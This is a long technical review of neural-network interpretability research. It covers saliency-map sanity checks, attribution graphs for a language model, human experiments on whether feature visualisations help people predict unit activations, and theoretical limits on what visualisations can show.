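Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the tests are scored. The tests compare maps using a similarity measure that depends on the covariance between them. Two maps of pure noise have zero covariance, so they count as very different and score almost perfectly, although they explain nothing. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass.

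Randomising the top layers also changes less than one might expect. In a VGG-16 network with random weights above layer 12, the maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and left the surface of a lake unmarked. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the higher layers can't either, so an accurate map should leave it unmarked both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry the signal past the randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation remained correlated.

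Their most surprising result comes from a test that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and checks whether the class score falls where the map predicts. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, although it fails the other one. Both results may be sound. Covering the main object usually lowers the score, so a map that only outlines that object could do well, even if the method would produce the same outline for a random network.

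The randomisation tests are best used to reject methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. No one has settled which method should replace the rejected ones. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the gradient with a softened version that lets some signal through units and pooling positions that the true gradient blocks, much as the 2018 researchers had done for max-pooling. The softened version did better in 46 of 60 comparisons, which covered three networks and five measures of quality. As the dispute over guided backpropagation shows, though, a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

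### Attribution graphs for language models

The closest current counterpart to the 2018 tools comes from Anthropic, where Olah now works. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to draw the steps between a prompt and the next token as a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

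A language model of this type alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. Between them, MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, the ordinary layers of weighted sums) process the information at each position. The units in the MLP layers are often polysemantic, so a graph made of them would be hard to read. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to take over the work of the MLP layers using cleaner features. For layer ℓ it computes

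output of layer ℓ ≈ Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. A feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. Training minimises the error in these outputs plus a penalty on active features, so most features are at zero for any given token. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active per token.

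Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The largest one for an 18-layer research model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To patch the copy for a single prompt, they record how far off each layer's output is and add the difference back as a fixed "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of positions, to those of the original model. The patched copy then gives exactly the original output. It would do so even if its features worked quite differently from the original, so the match is not evidence that the two share a mechanism.

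The patching does make attribution simpler. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where w is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. This is activation times gradient again. With the attention patterns held constant, the input to each feature, before its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows. The researchers have avoided the problem of interactions by building a model in which the direct links are linear.

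The full graph can have millions of arrows. A program prunes it to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses roughly 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and merge similar ones by hand. This is a new form of the 2018 compromise, because the merged groups lose detail and apply to only one prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph contains two routes to this answer: a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin, and a longer route that works out the state first. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both branches lead to features that promote "Austin".

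The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself by pushing groups of features to negative values.

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that isn't a capital.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

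The swap is the strongest of these results because it produced a specific new answer that had been predicted from the graph, whereas damage to almost any part of a model can spoil its answer. The changes in other features are weaker evidence. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. The researchers acknowledge this and regard the model's outputs as the best evidence. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

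*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, according to the paper, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example shows that Haiku can use a two-step route, but not how often it does.

### Where the graphs fail

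Attention is the largest omission, because the graph takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", which is easy to guess, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Only further investigation outside the graph found features that seem to mark the correct option.

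Error nodes hide the computation in other cases. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly everything the graph showed on the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. A graph also leaves out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, a researcher would need to know why those "can't answer" features stayed off.

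Feature labels can be wrong even when the graph is complete. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features for sums such as 36 + 59 from text examples alone. For example, they had labelled a feature "the answer ends in 5" when it stood for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They found these mistakes by checking each feature against all 10,000 two-digit problems, a check that few other topics allow.

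They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. When they disturbed the patched copy and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

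Some of this comes from making the graphs readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a path of seven "Copenhagen" features activating one another in turn. The cross-layer version reduces them to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the graph misrepresents that process.

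### Extensions and outside checks

Anthropic's researchers took up the attention problem within months. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns by interactions between pairs of features and add these explanations to the graphs.

Other groups can now run the method. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes the graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users change features and see how the output changes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which previously took a lot of resources. It cites a replication by the company Goodfire, which tried circuit tracing on a simple mechanism that was already known. Known mechanisms are good for outside checks because people can tell when the graph is wrong.

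Most of the 2026 work extends the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer to apply it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text. Human experts derive the final circuit from the graph, so it depends on their judgement, as Anthropic's hand-made groups do.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, and tests its use of transcoders. Transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas sparse autoencoders, the more common tool for finding features, reconstruct the output from itself. The researchers trained both kinds at an early, a middle and a late block, separately for image and text. With equally few active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly better in all six settings, even though prediction looks like the harder task.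 This removes one reason to avoid transcoders, but it doesn't show whether the graphs built from them are right.

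## Experiments on whether visualisations help people predict a network

A good description of a channel should let someone predict how the channel will respond to a new image. Researchers never tested most of the pictures described so far in this way. They judged them by eye, often after choosing which ones to show. Starting in 2020, a group in Tübingen showed the pictures to other people and counted how often their predictions were right.

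### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested images made with the 2017 recipe on GoogLeNet, which they call Inception V1. In the full version of the task, a participant sees 18 reference images for one channel, nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between the two groups. One activates the channel strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one and rate their confidence. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

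The reference images are either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet. In a third condition there are none, which shows how far people get from the query images alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, builds this control into a general measure called explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without explanation).

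The first experiment tested 10 participants, all familiar with such networks, on 45 channels from nine layers. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. When they were right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and more often very confident. The synthetic images clearly contain information about the channel, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped participants more.

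The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and 80 channels. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strongest, nine weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | nine strongest, nine weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | one strongest | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The score for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, while the score for synthetic images fell by ten points. The channels and the participants both differed, so the cause is unclear, but 82% is probably close to the highest score people can reach with synthetic images. Lay people and experts performed about equally well (p = 0.44).

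Nine of the channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these nine than on the 36 random channels. The difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59) alone, but it was when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two (p = 0.035). The gap should have been much larger if published pictures made channels look far easier to interpret than they usually are. An experiment with ten people and nine hand-picked channels can't rule out a moderate effect, but selection does not explain why people did worse with synthetic images than with photographs.

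People's impressions of the pictures varied much more than one would expect from their scores. Participants rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs that most activated a channel, on a scale from −100 to +100. Their ratings differed widely and averaged close to neutral. Some channels were also easy with one kind of image and hard with the other. For one channel in the layer mixed4d, four of ten people were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs, and for one in mixed5b it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not tell how they had done it.

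### What the task favours

The researchers wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best, so they paired query photographs that activated the channel very strongly and very weakly. The strong one was among the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the channel most, and the weak one was among the 20 that activated it least. Two such photographs usually differ in many ways, so a rough idea of the channel may be enough to tell them apart. Some participants recognised the weak photograph and chose the other by elimination.

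The task may also favour photographs as references, since the query images are photographs chosen by the same rule. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network treats natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualisation consider its independence from natural images an advantage, because it is supposed to isolate what a channel detects. That advantage did not appear on ordinary photographs. The reply does not cover unnatural inputs such as adversarial examples, for which a photograph might be a poor guide.

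The synthetic reference images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the level photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. The readable images therefore show what a channel does at activations far above any that the experiment's photographs produced.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

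A person can pass this test by matching whole scenes. If a channel detects beaks and its top photographs are full of branches, someone who looks for branches will often choose correctly. Synthetic images should be most likely to help in a task that requires knowing which part of a photograph activates the channel.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such a task for the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowers the activation most in one copy, and where it leaves the activation highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activates the channel more.

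The experiment used 323 crowd workers, two experts (the paper's first two authors) and channels from nine layers. Each crowd worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four synthetic images;
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch;
- no reference images.

People were right in 68 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with no references. Explanation utility was therefore about eight percentage points for the synthetic images and six or seven for the alternatives. Only the difference from having no references was statistically significant. The two experts did 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd, so carelessness can't explain much of the low scores.

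People score 60% without references because some parts of a photograph matter to most channels. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is right about 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area, even though neither rule uses any information about the channel.

In this experiment, photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic images did, which gives some support to the idea that photographs show too much besides the cause. But the synthetic images didn't help more than the photographs either. Nor did the blurred photographs, which point directly at the important patch, so part of the difficulty may lie in the task. For some images the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A fixed square is also imprecise, since it may cover half of an eye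 and a lot of fur. Still, for the channels tested, the result rules out the idea that seeing a few of these pictures gives most people a reliable sense of what drives the activation.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because having more units reduces the need for one unit to respond to several things, but they might also be harder.

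Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original two-photograph task to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others were trained first on 400 million images from the web. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their attention checks.

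No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though somewhat less often for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were not more interpretable. With synthetic references, interpretability may have fallen as accuracy rose.

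Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for all nine networks. One was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network from which Engstrom and colleagues had obtained recognisable images without a regulariser. Its synthetic images were significantly more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 and every other network except GoogLeNet, but still far less useful than photographs.

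The 2017 recipe for making synthetic images may also have lowered the newer networks' scores with those images. Researchers had tuned it on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues later showed that it produces too much fine detail on a vision transformer. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every choice in the recipe. The scores with photographs do not depend on the recipe, so they are better evidence that scale did not help.

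A small change to the task produced the most damaging result. For two networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but chose less extreme query images, at the first step from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores with photographs fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images dropped almost to chance. Units that had been easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

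The harder query images may test a different kind of behaviour. For example, a unit might activate strongly for snow and more weakly for dogs. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapers off smoothly, so they consider the task fair. But two kinds of input can produce overlapping activations, so a single peak doesn't show that the unit responds to only one kind of thing. In either case, people could not predict the unit well outside its extreme activations, and Oikarinen and Weng's measurements suggest that these less extreme activations account for most of a channel's effect on the output.

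All of these scores are for single units. If a network represents a feature as a direction across many units, people may be able to interpret the direction even if they fail on each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people did well enough on single units to show that studying them is not entirely misguided.

### Replacing the participants

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a program trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

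Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a query image q, let s(q, E) be its average similarity to the images in a set E. The method computes

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

which is positive if q looks more like the strong references than the weak ones. With q⁺ as the strong query and q⁻ as the weak one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

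Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives 0.3 for the strong query and −0.1 for the weak one. The strong query's difference is 0.4 larger, so p is above one half by an amount that depends on the constant α. The researchers set α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. The average of p over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

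The score agreed closely with the human results from 2023, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because each unit's human score is an average of about 30 answers. The researchers then tested the score on new units. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. As the researchers had predicted, people found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring units harder.

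Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. The 2023 study of nine networks had found only a hint of this.

Another automated comparison gives partly opposite results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear, how similar and how mixed a unit's example images look, and checks these measures in user studies. Vision transformers usually score low on them, but so do small convolutional networks with poor accuracy. The two methods define interpretability differently, so both trends could be real, and whether better networks are harder to interpret depends on the definition.

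The machine score predicts very well where people succeed at the original task, although it uses only DreamSim's comparison of how whole images look and no hypothesis about the channel. A high score therefore means that a unit's strongest images resemble one another and differ from its weakest. People who choose correctly may well understand more than that, but the task does not require it.

This matters if somebody trains networks to score highly, which the researchers mention as a possible use. Such training could produce units that respond to one kind of thing, or units for which the few most strongly activating images look alike while the moderately activating ones remain as mixed as before. *AutoPsych* extends the approach to an odd-one-out task, again with similarity models in place of people, and would need the same caution.

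### The demand for claims that could turn out false

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuition. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This channel's picture looks like a curve" is hardly falsifiable, because no behaviour of the network would contradict it. They also warned that a striking picture can make people feel they understand the network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it, and recommended that researchers be most sceptical of the results that feel most intuitive.

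They illustrate the remedy by improving one hypothesis in stages:

1. Units that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks function. ("Foundation" is too vague to test.)
2. If such units matter, we should find some. (A network could contain them without relying on them.)
3. If such units are necessary for the best accuracy, switching them off should lower it.
4. If they are necessary, switching off units that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each unit is. If the network relies more on directions across units, removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single units.

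The last version predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction, and includes a competing hypothesis with a different prediction. Earlier studies that ran such tests gave Morcos and Leavitt reason for doubt. For example, researchers had found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but when others switched it off, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. Morcos and Leavitt also cite one study in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only a little.

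Supporters of visualisation can reply that a picture is a starting point for investigation. Borowski and colleagues describe a "natural science" approach, which they associate with Olah, in which researchers study one network at length and make empirical claims that stand until somebody refutes them. Morcos and Leavitt accept much of this, writing that a method need not test a hypothesis itself and can supply an intuition for other methods to test.

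A picture that is right only some of the time can be valuable if somebody checks it afterwards. In 2015, for example, conv5_2 appeared to detect dog faces, but its synthetic images suggested that it also responded to flowers, and the live display confirmed this.

The experiments with participants provide little evidence about this use, because people had a fixed set of images and could not try one of their own to see what the channel did. The closest condition mixed photographs with synthetic images, as researchers often do, and it gave no advantage over either kind alone. A fair test would let two groups of researchers investigate the same channels, one with synthetic images and one without, and count how many of each group's hypotheses survived testing. Until somebody runs one, the reply is a reasonable defence of looking at the images, but it does not support papers that do nothing more.

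### Ratings and written descriptions since 2025

Newer methods produce more realistic images than the 2017 recipe did, so people might now predict better from them. The human study by Zhou and colleagues, in which raters preferred diffusion samples to MACO's images, doesn't settle this because nobody had to predict a feature's response to a new image. Raters saw four images for each feature without knowing which method had made them, briefly described what the images had in common, and scored their clarity from 1 to 4. They can agree that four pictures show a cable even if the feature responds to many other things, and the 2020 study had already shown that people's impressions of a picture don't reliably indicate how useful it is.

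For language models, the usual explanation of a feature is a sentence written by another language model, which is shown texts that activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two dominant systems for scoring these sentences. In OpenAI's 2023 system, GPT-4 is given the sentence and predicts the feature's activation on each token of a new text, a method called simulation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open models and an easier task called detection, in which the model only predicts which excerpts activate the feature.

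Both are forward prediction with a machine as the participant, and need the control that Borowski and colleagues used. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts, patterns in the test data that allow a good score without the explanation. The occlusion experiment had the same problem, since people reached 60% without reference images. A score of 70% with a written description is impressive if the scorer gets 50% without it, but much less impressive if the scorer gets 65%.

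A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be hard to interpret or the sentence may describe it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point this out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* and therefore remove the sentence from the test. They define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, which is nearly the 2020 task with text in place of photographs. Either people or language models can take the test, and Paulo and Belrose compare the two groups' scores.

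None of these studies compares how well people predict activations from synthetic images and from real photographs, so the advantage photographs had in the older comparison remains untested for the newest methods.

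## Consistency checks and proofs about what visualisations can show

When participants fail to predict a channel's behaviour from its synthetic images, either the images or the participants may be at fault. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the images without participants by comparing a network's responses to visualisations with its responses to photographs. They also proved limits on what anyone can infer about a function from its highest and lowest points.

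### Following an image through the layers

If an optimised image for "Samoyed" shows how a classifier recognises Samoyeds, it should activate many of the intermediate units that photographs of Samoyeds activate, such as detectors for white fur and pointed ears. If it reaches a high logit mostly through other units, it shows a different computation from the one the classifier performs on photographs.

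Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on GoogLeNet with images made by the 2017 method. They visualised the units of the last layer because each one stands for a known class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared activations across 138 layers and sub-layers. They estimated that comparing the photographs of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

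For each pair of images, they ranked the activations in a layer by size and computed the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Raw correlations are hard to judge, because two photographs of cats differ in many ways and a cat and an airplane may share a blue sky. The researchers therefore rescaled them:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

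Here r_vis is the correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between photographs within a class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs from different classes. A score of 1 means that a visualisation is as close to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is no closer to them than photographs of other classes are. With the invented values r_vis = 0.21, r_same = 0.30 and r_diff = 0.20, the score is 0.1.

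The scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

Low scores in the earliest layers would matter less, since those layers detect edges and colours that an image of a cat can have in any arrangement. Low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because Olah and colleagues had described the units there as detectors for textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain. The rise in the final layers is only slightly reassuring, because an image optimised to activate a last-layer unit has to produce suitable activations just below it, and it can do so through unusual processing in earlier layers.

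### Other reasons for a low score

Any unfamiliar image might get a low score, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, on which standard networks are roughly 10% to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same kind of object still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary differences between sets of photographs therefore don't explain the visualisations' low scores. Visualisations may be much stranger than anything in NINCO, but they would still be a poor guide to how a network processes photographs.

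The layout of the images is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them (64 channels with 12,544 positions each). A photograph usually shows one dog near the middle, while an optimised image may repeat a dog's head across the whole frame. The same snout detector could be active in both images but in different places, which would lower the correlation. Comparing each channel's total activation would show how much of the gap comes from layout and how much from the network using different detectors.

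The check also covers only one network, one method and the units of the last layer. A hidden channel has fewer layers beneath it, so its visualisation might stay closer to the path that photographs take. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right. In one of their examples, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Real photographs pass by definition, but they can also mislead, as the top photographs for conv5_2 did.

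Newer methods might score higher partly because they optimise for something close to what the check measures. Görgün and colleagues, for example, optimise their images to match the activations that photographs produce inside the network. A good score would show that this optimisation had worked, but it would be weaker independent evidence than the same score from a method that never used those activations.

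### What the extremes of a function reveal

The images that maximise and minimise a unit's activation mark the highest and lowest points of a function. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows both images, and the activation for each, can predict the unit's activation for any other input.

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.8, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives about 0.107. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which function they have, so they can't say whether the value at 0.8 is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

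Predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, here 0.5, gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, for neural networks in general, no method based on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, or be guaranteed to tell whether the activation for a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof uses two functions that reach the same minimum and maximum at the same two inputs. One stays at the minimum until halfway between those inputs and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs first, reaches the maximum at the halfway point and stays there. At that point the functions differ by the full range, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Because both functions consist of a few straight pieces, a network whose units compute max(0, z) can reproduce them exactly.

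The result still holds if the function is known to always rise or always fall, or to come from a network trained to minimise its error. For convex functions, which never curve downwards, no method can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, of the classes they study, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input can always be predicted exactly. If the function's steepness has a known and sufficiently low limit, the extremes can at least show whether a value lies nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

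Even a weighted sum of two pixels can defeat the viewer. Consider two invented units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and g(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9.

If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the units f and g both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 1) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 0). At (1, 1), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

This example depends on how the search limits the pixels. If it fixes the image's norm instead, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to the unit's weights, so the images for f and g would look quite different. Erhan and colleagues had noted this proportionality for first-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make prediction possible for such functions.

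### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem describes a worst case. For every unit that a viewer predicts correctly, there is another function with the same extremes that the viewer would predict wrongly, but training may rarely produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. They leave open how often networks learn such functions, since answering would require knowing which functions training tends to produce.

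People did better than chance with synthetic images in the Tübingen experiments, so these images are informative about at least some trained units. The theorem is compatible with this result because it rules out only a guarantee of success. The participants mostly compared photographs from the two ends of a unit's range, where knowing the extremes should help most. Scores fell almost to chance with less extreme photographs.

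Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, using 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human scores. They started from photographs that activated each unit strongly and measured how much the gradient changed direction between the first steps of optimisation. Units with smaller changes were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary, but it suggests that networks might be designed to make their visualisations more reliable.

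Researchers can usually look at several optimised images and top photographs as well as the extremes, but these don't remove the difficulty, because two functions can share their five highest points and still differ nearby. Measurements at ordinary inputs help much more. At x = 0.5, the function x gives 0.5 and x¹⁰ gives about 0.001, so one measurement is enough to distinguish them. Running the network on photographs that activate a unit moderately therefore provides information that the unit's maxima don't.

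The method of Zhou and colleagues avoids the theorem in a different way. They describe a feature by a distribution of images q, which they derive from the natural distribution p. Solving their formula for the activation s gives

s(x) = (1/β) · log(q(x)/p(x)) + constant,

so anyone who knew p, q and β completely could work out the difference in activation between any two natural images. A viewer who sees four samples knows far less. Still, further samples add information about the whole range of activations, whereas further copies of the maximum do not.

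Geirhos and colleagues also show that it is possible to build a network whose visualisations do not reflect its behaviour on natural images. They advise researchers to use visualisations for exploration, not confirmation, and to combine them with photographs and other methods.

### Several explanations for one network

Different functions can share the same visualisation. A single network can also have several explanations, even when researchers can measure everything inside it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for these multiple explanations in networks small enough to search almost completely (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

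Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and output 1 if either holds. Explaining the network requires identifying which method it uses and which units carry out each step.

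The network had two hidden layers of three units. The researchers searched it in two directions:

- They tried every circuit, meaning a subset of units and connections, with everything else removed. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activations of each circuit's units, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.
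- They took two candidate methods and looked for units that could carry out the steps. To test a match, they changed the activations of those units and checked that the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

The matches are more troubling than the circuits because they passed a test by intervention, not just a comparison of outputs. No network had exactly one interpretation, and the median number found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five.

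XOR is an unusually lenient test, though. Apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to account for. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

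Having several explanations may be harmless if they all predict and control the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison works better for two descriptions of the same units than for two circuits made of different units, because removing part of one of those circuits may leave the behaviour intact.

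### Alternative circuits in language models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C they should produce D. The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. A program removed the connections that mattered least to the output and kept the rest as the circuit. Three runs for each model and set of tokens gave 75 circuits.

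The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but this is weak evidence that the models copy them by different mechanisms. Connections found with one band also helped with the others, and those shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, probably because some connections are redundant. If either of two connections will do, a small difference in the data determines which one the program keeps.

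Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two separate rules and confirming by ablation that the models used different components for each. The tests distinguished the two. The copying result is therefore good evidence that circuits can differ while computing the same thing, although copying is a very simple task.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite. It measured whether circuits obtained under different but defensible choices of analysis could replace one another, and found that they could not. Evidently, only some differences between circuits are superficial, so researchers have to test which kind they have found.

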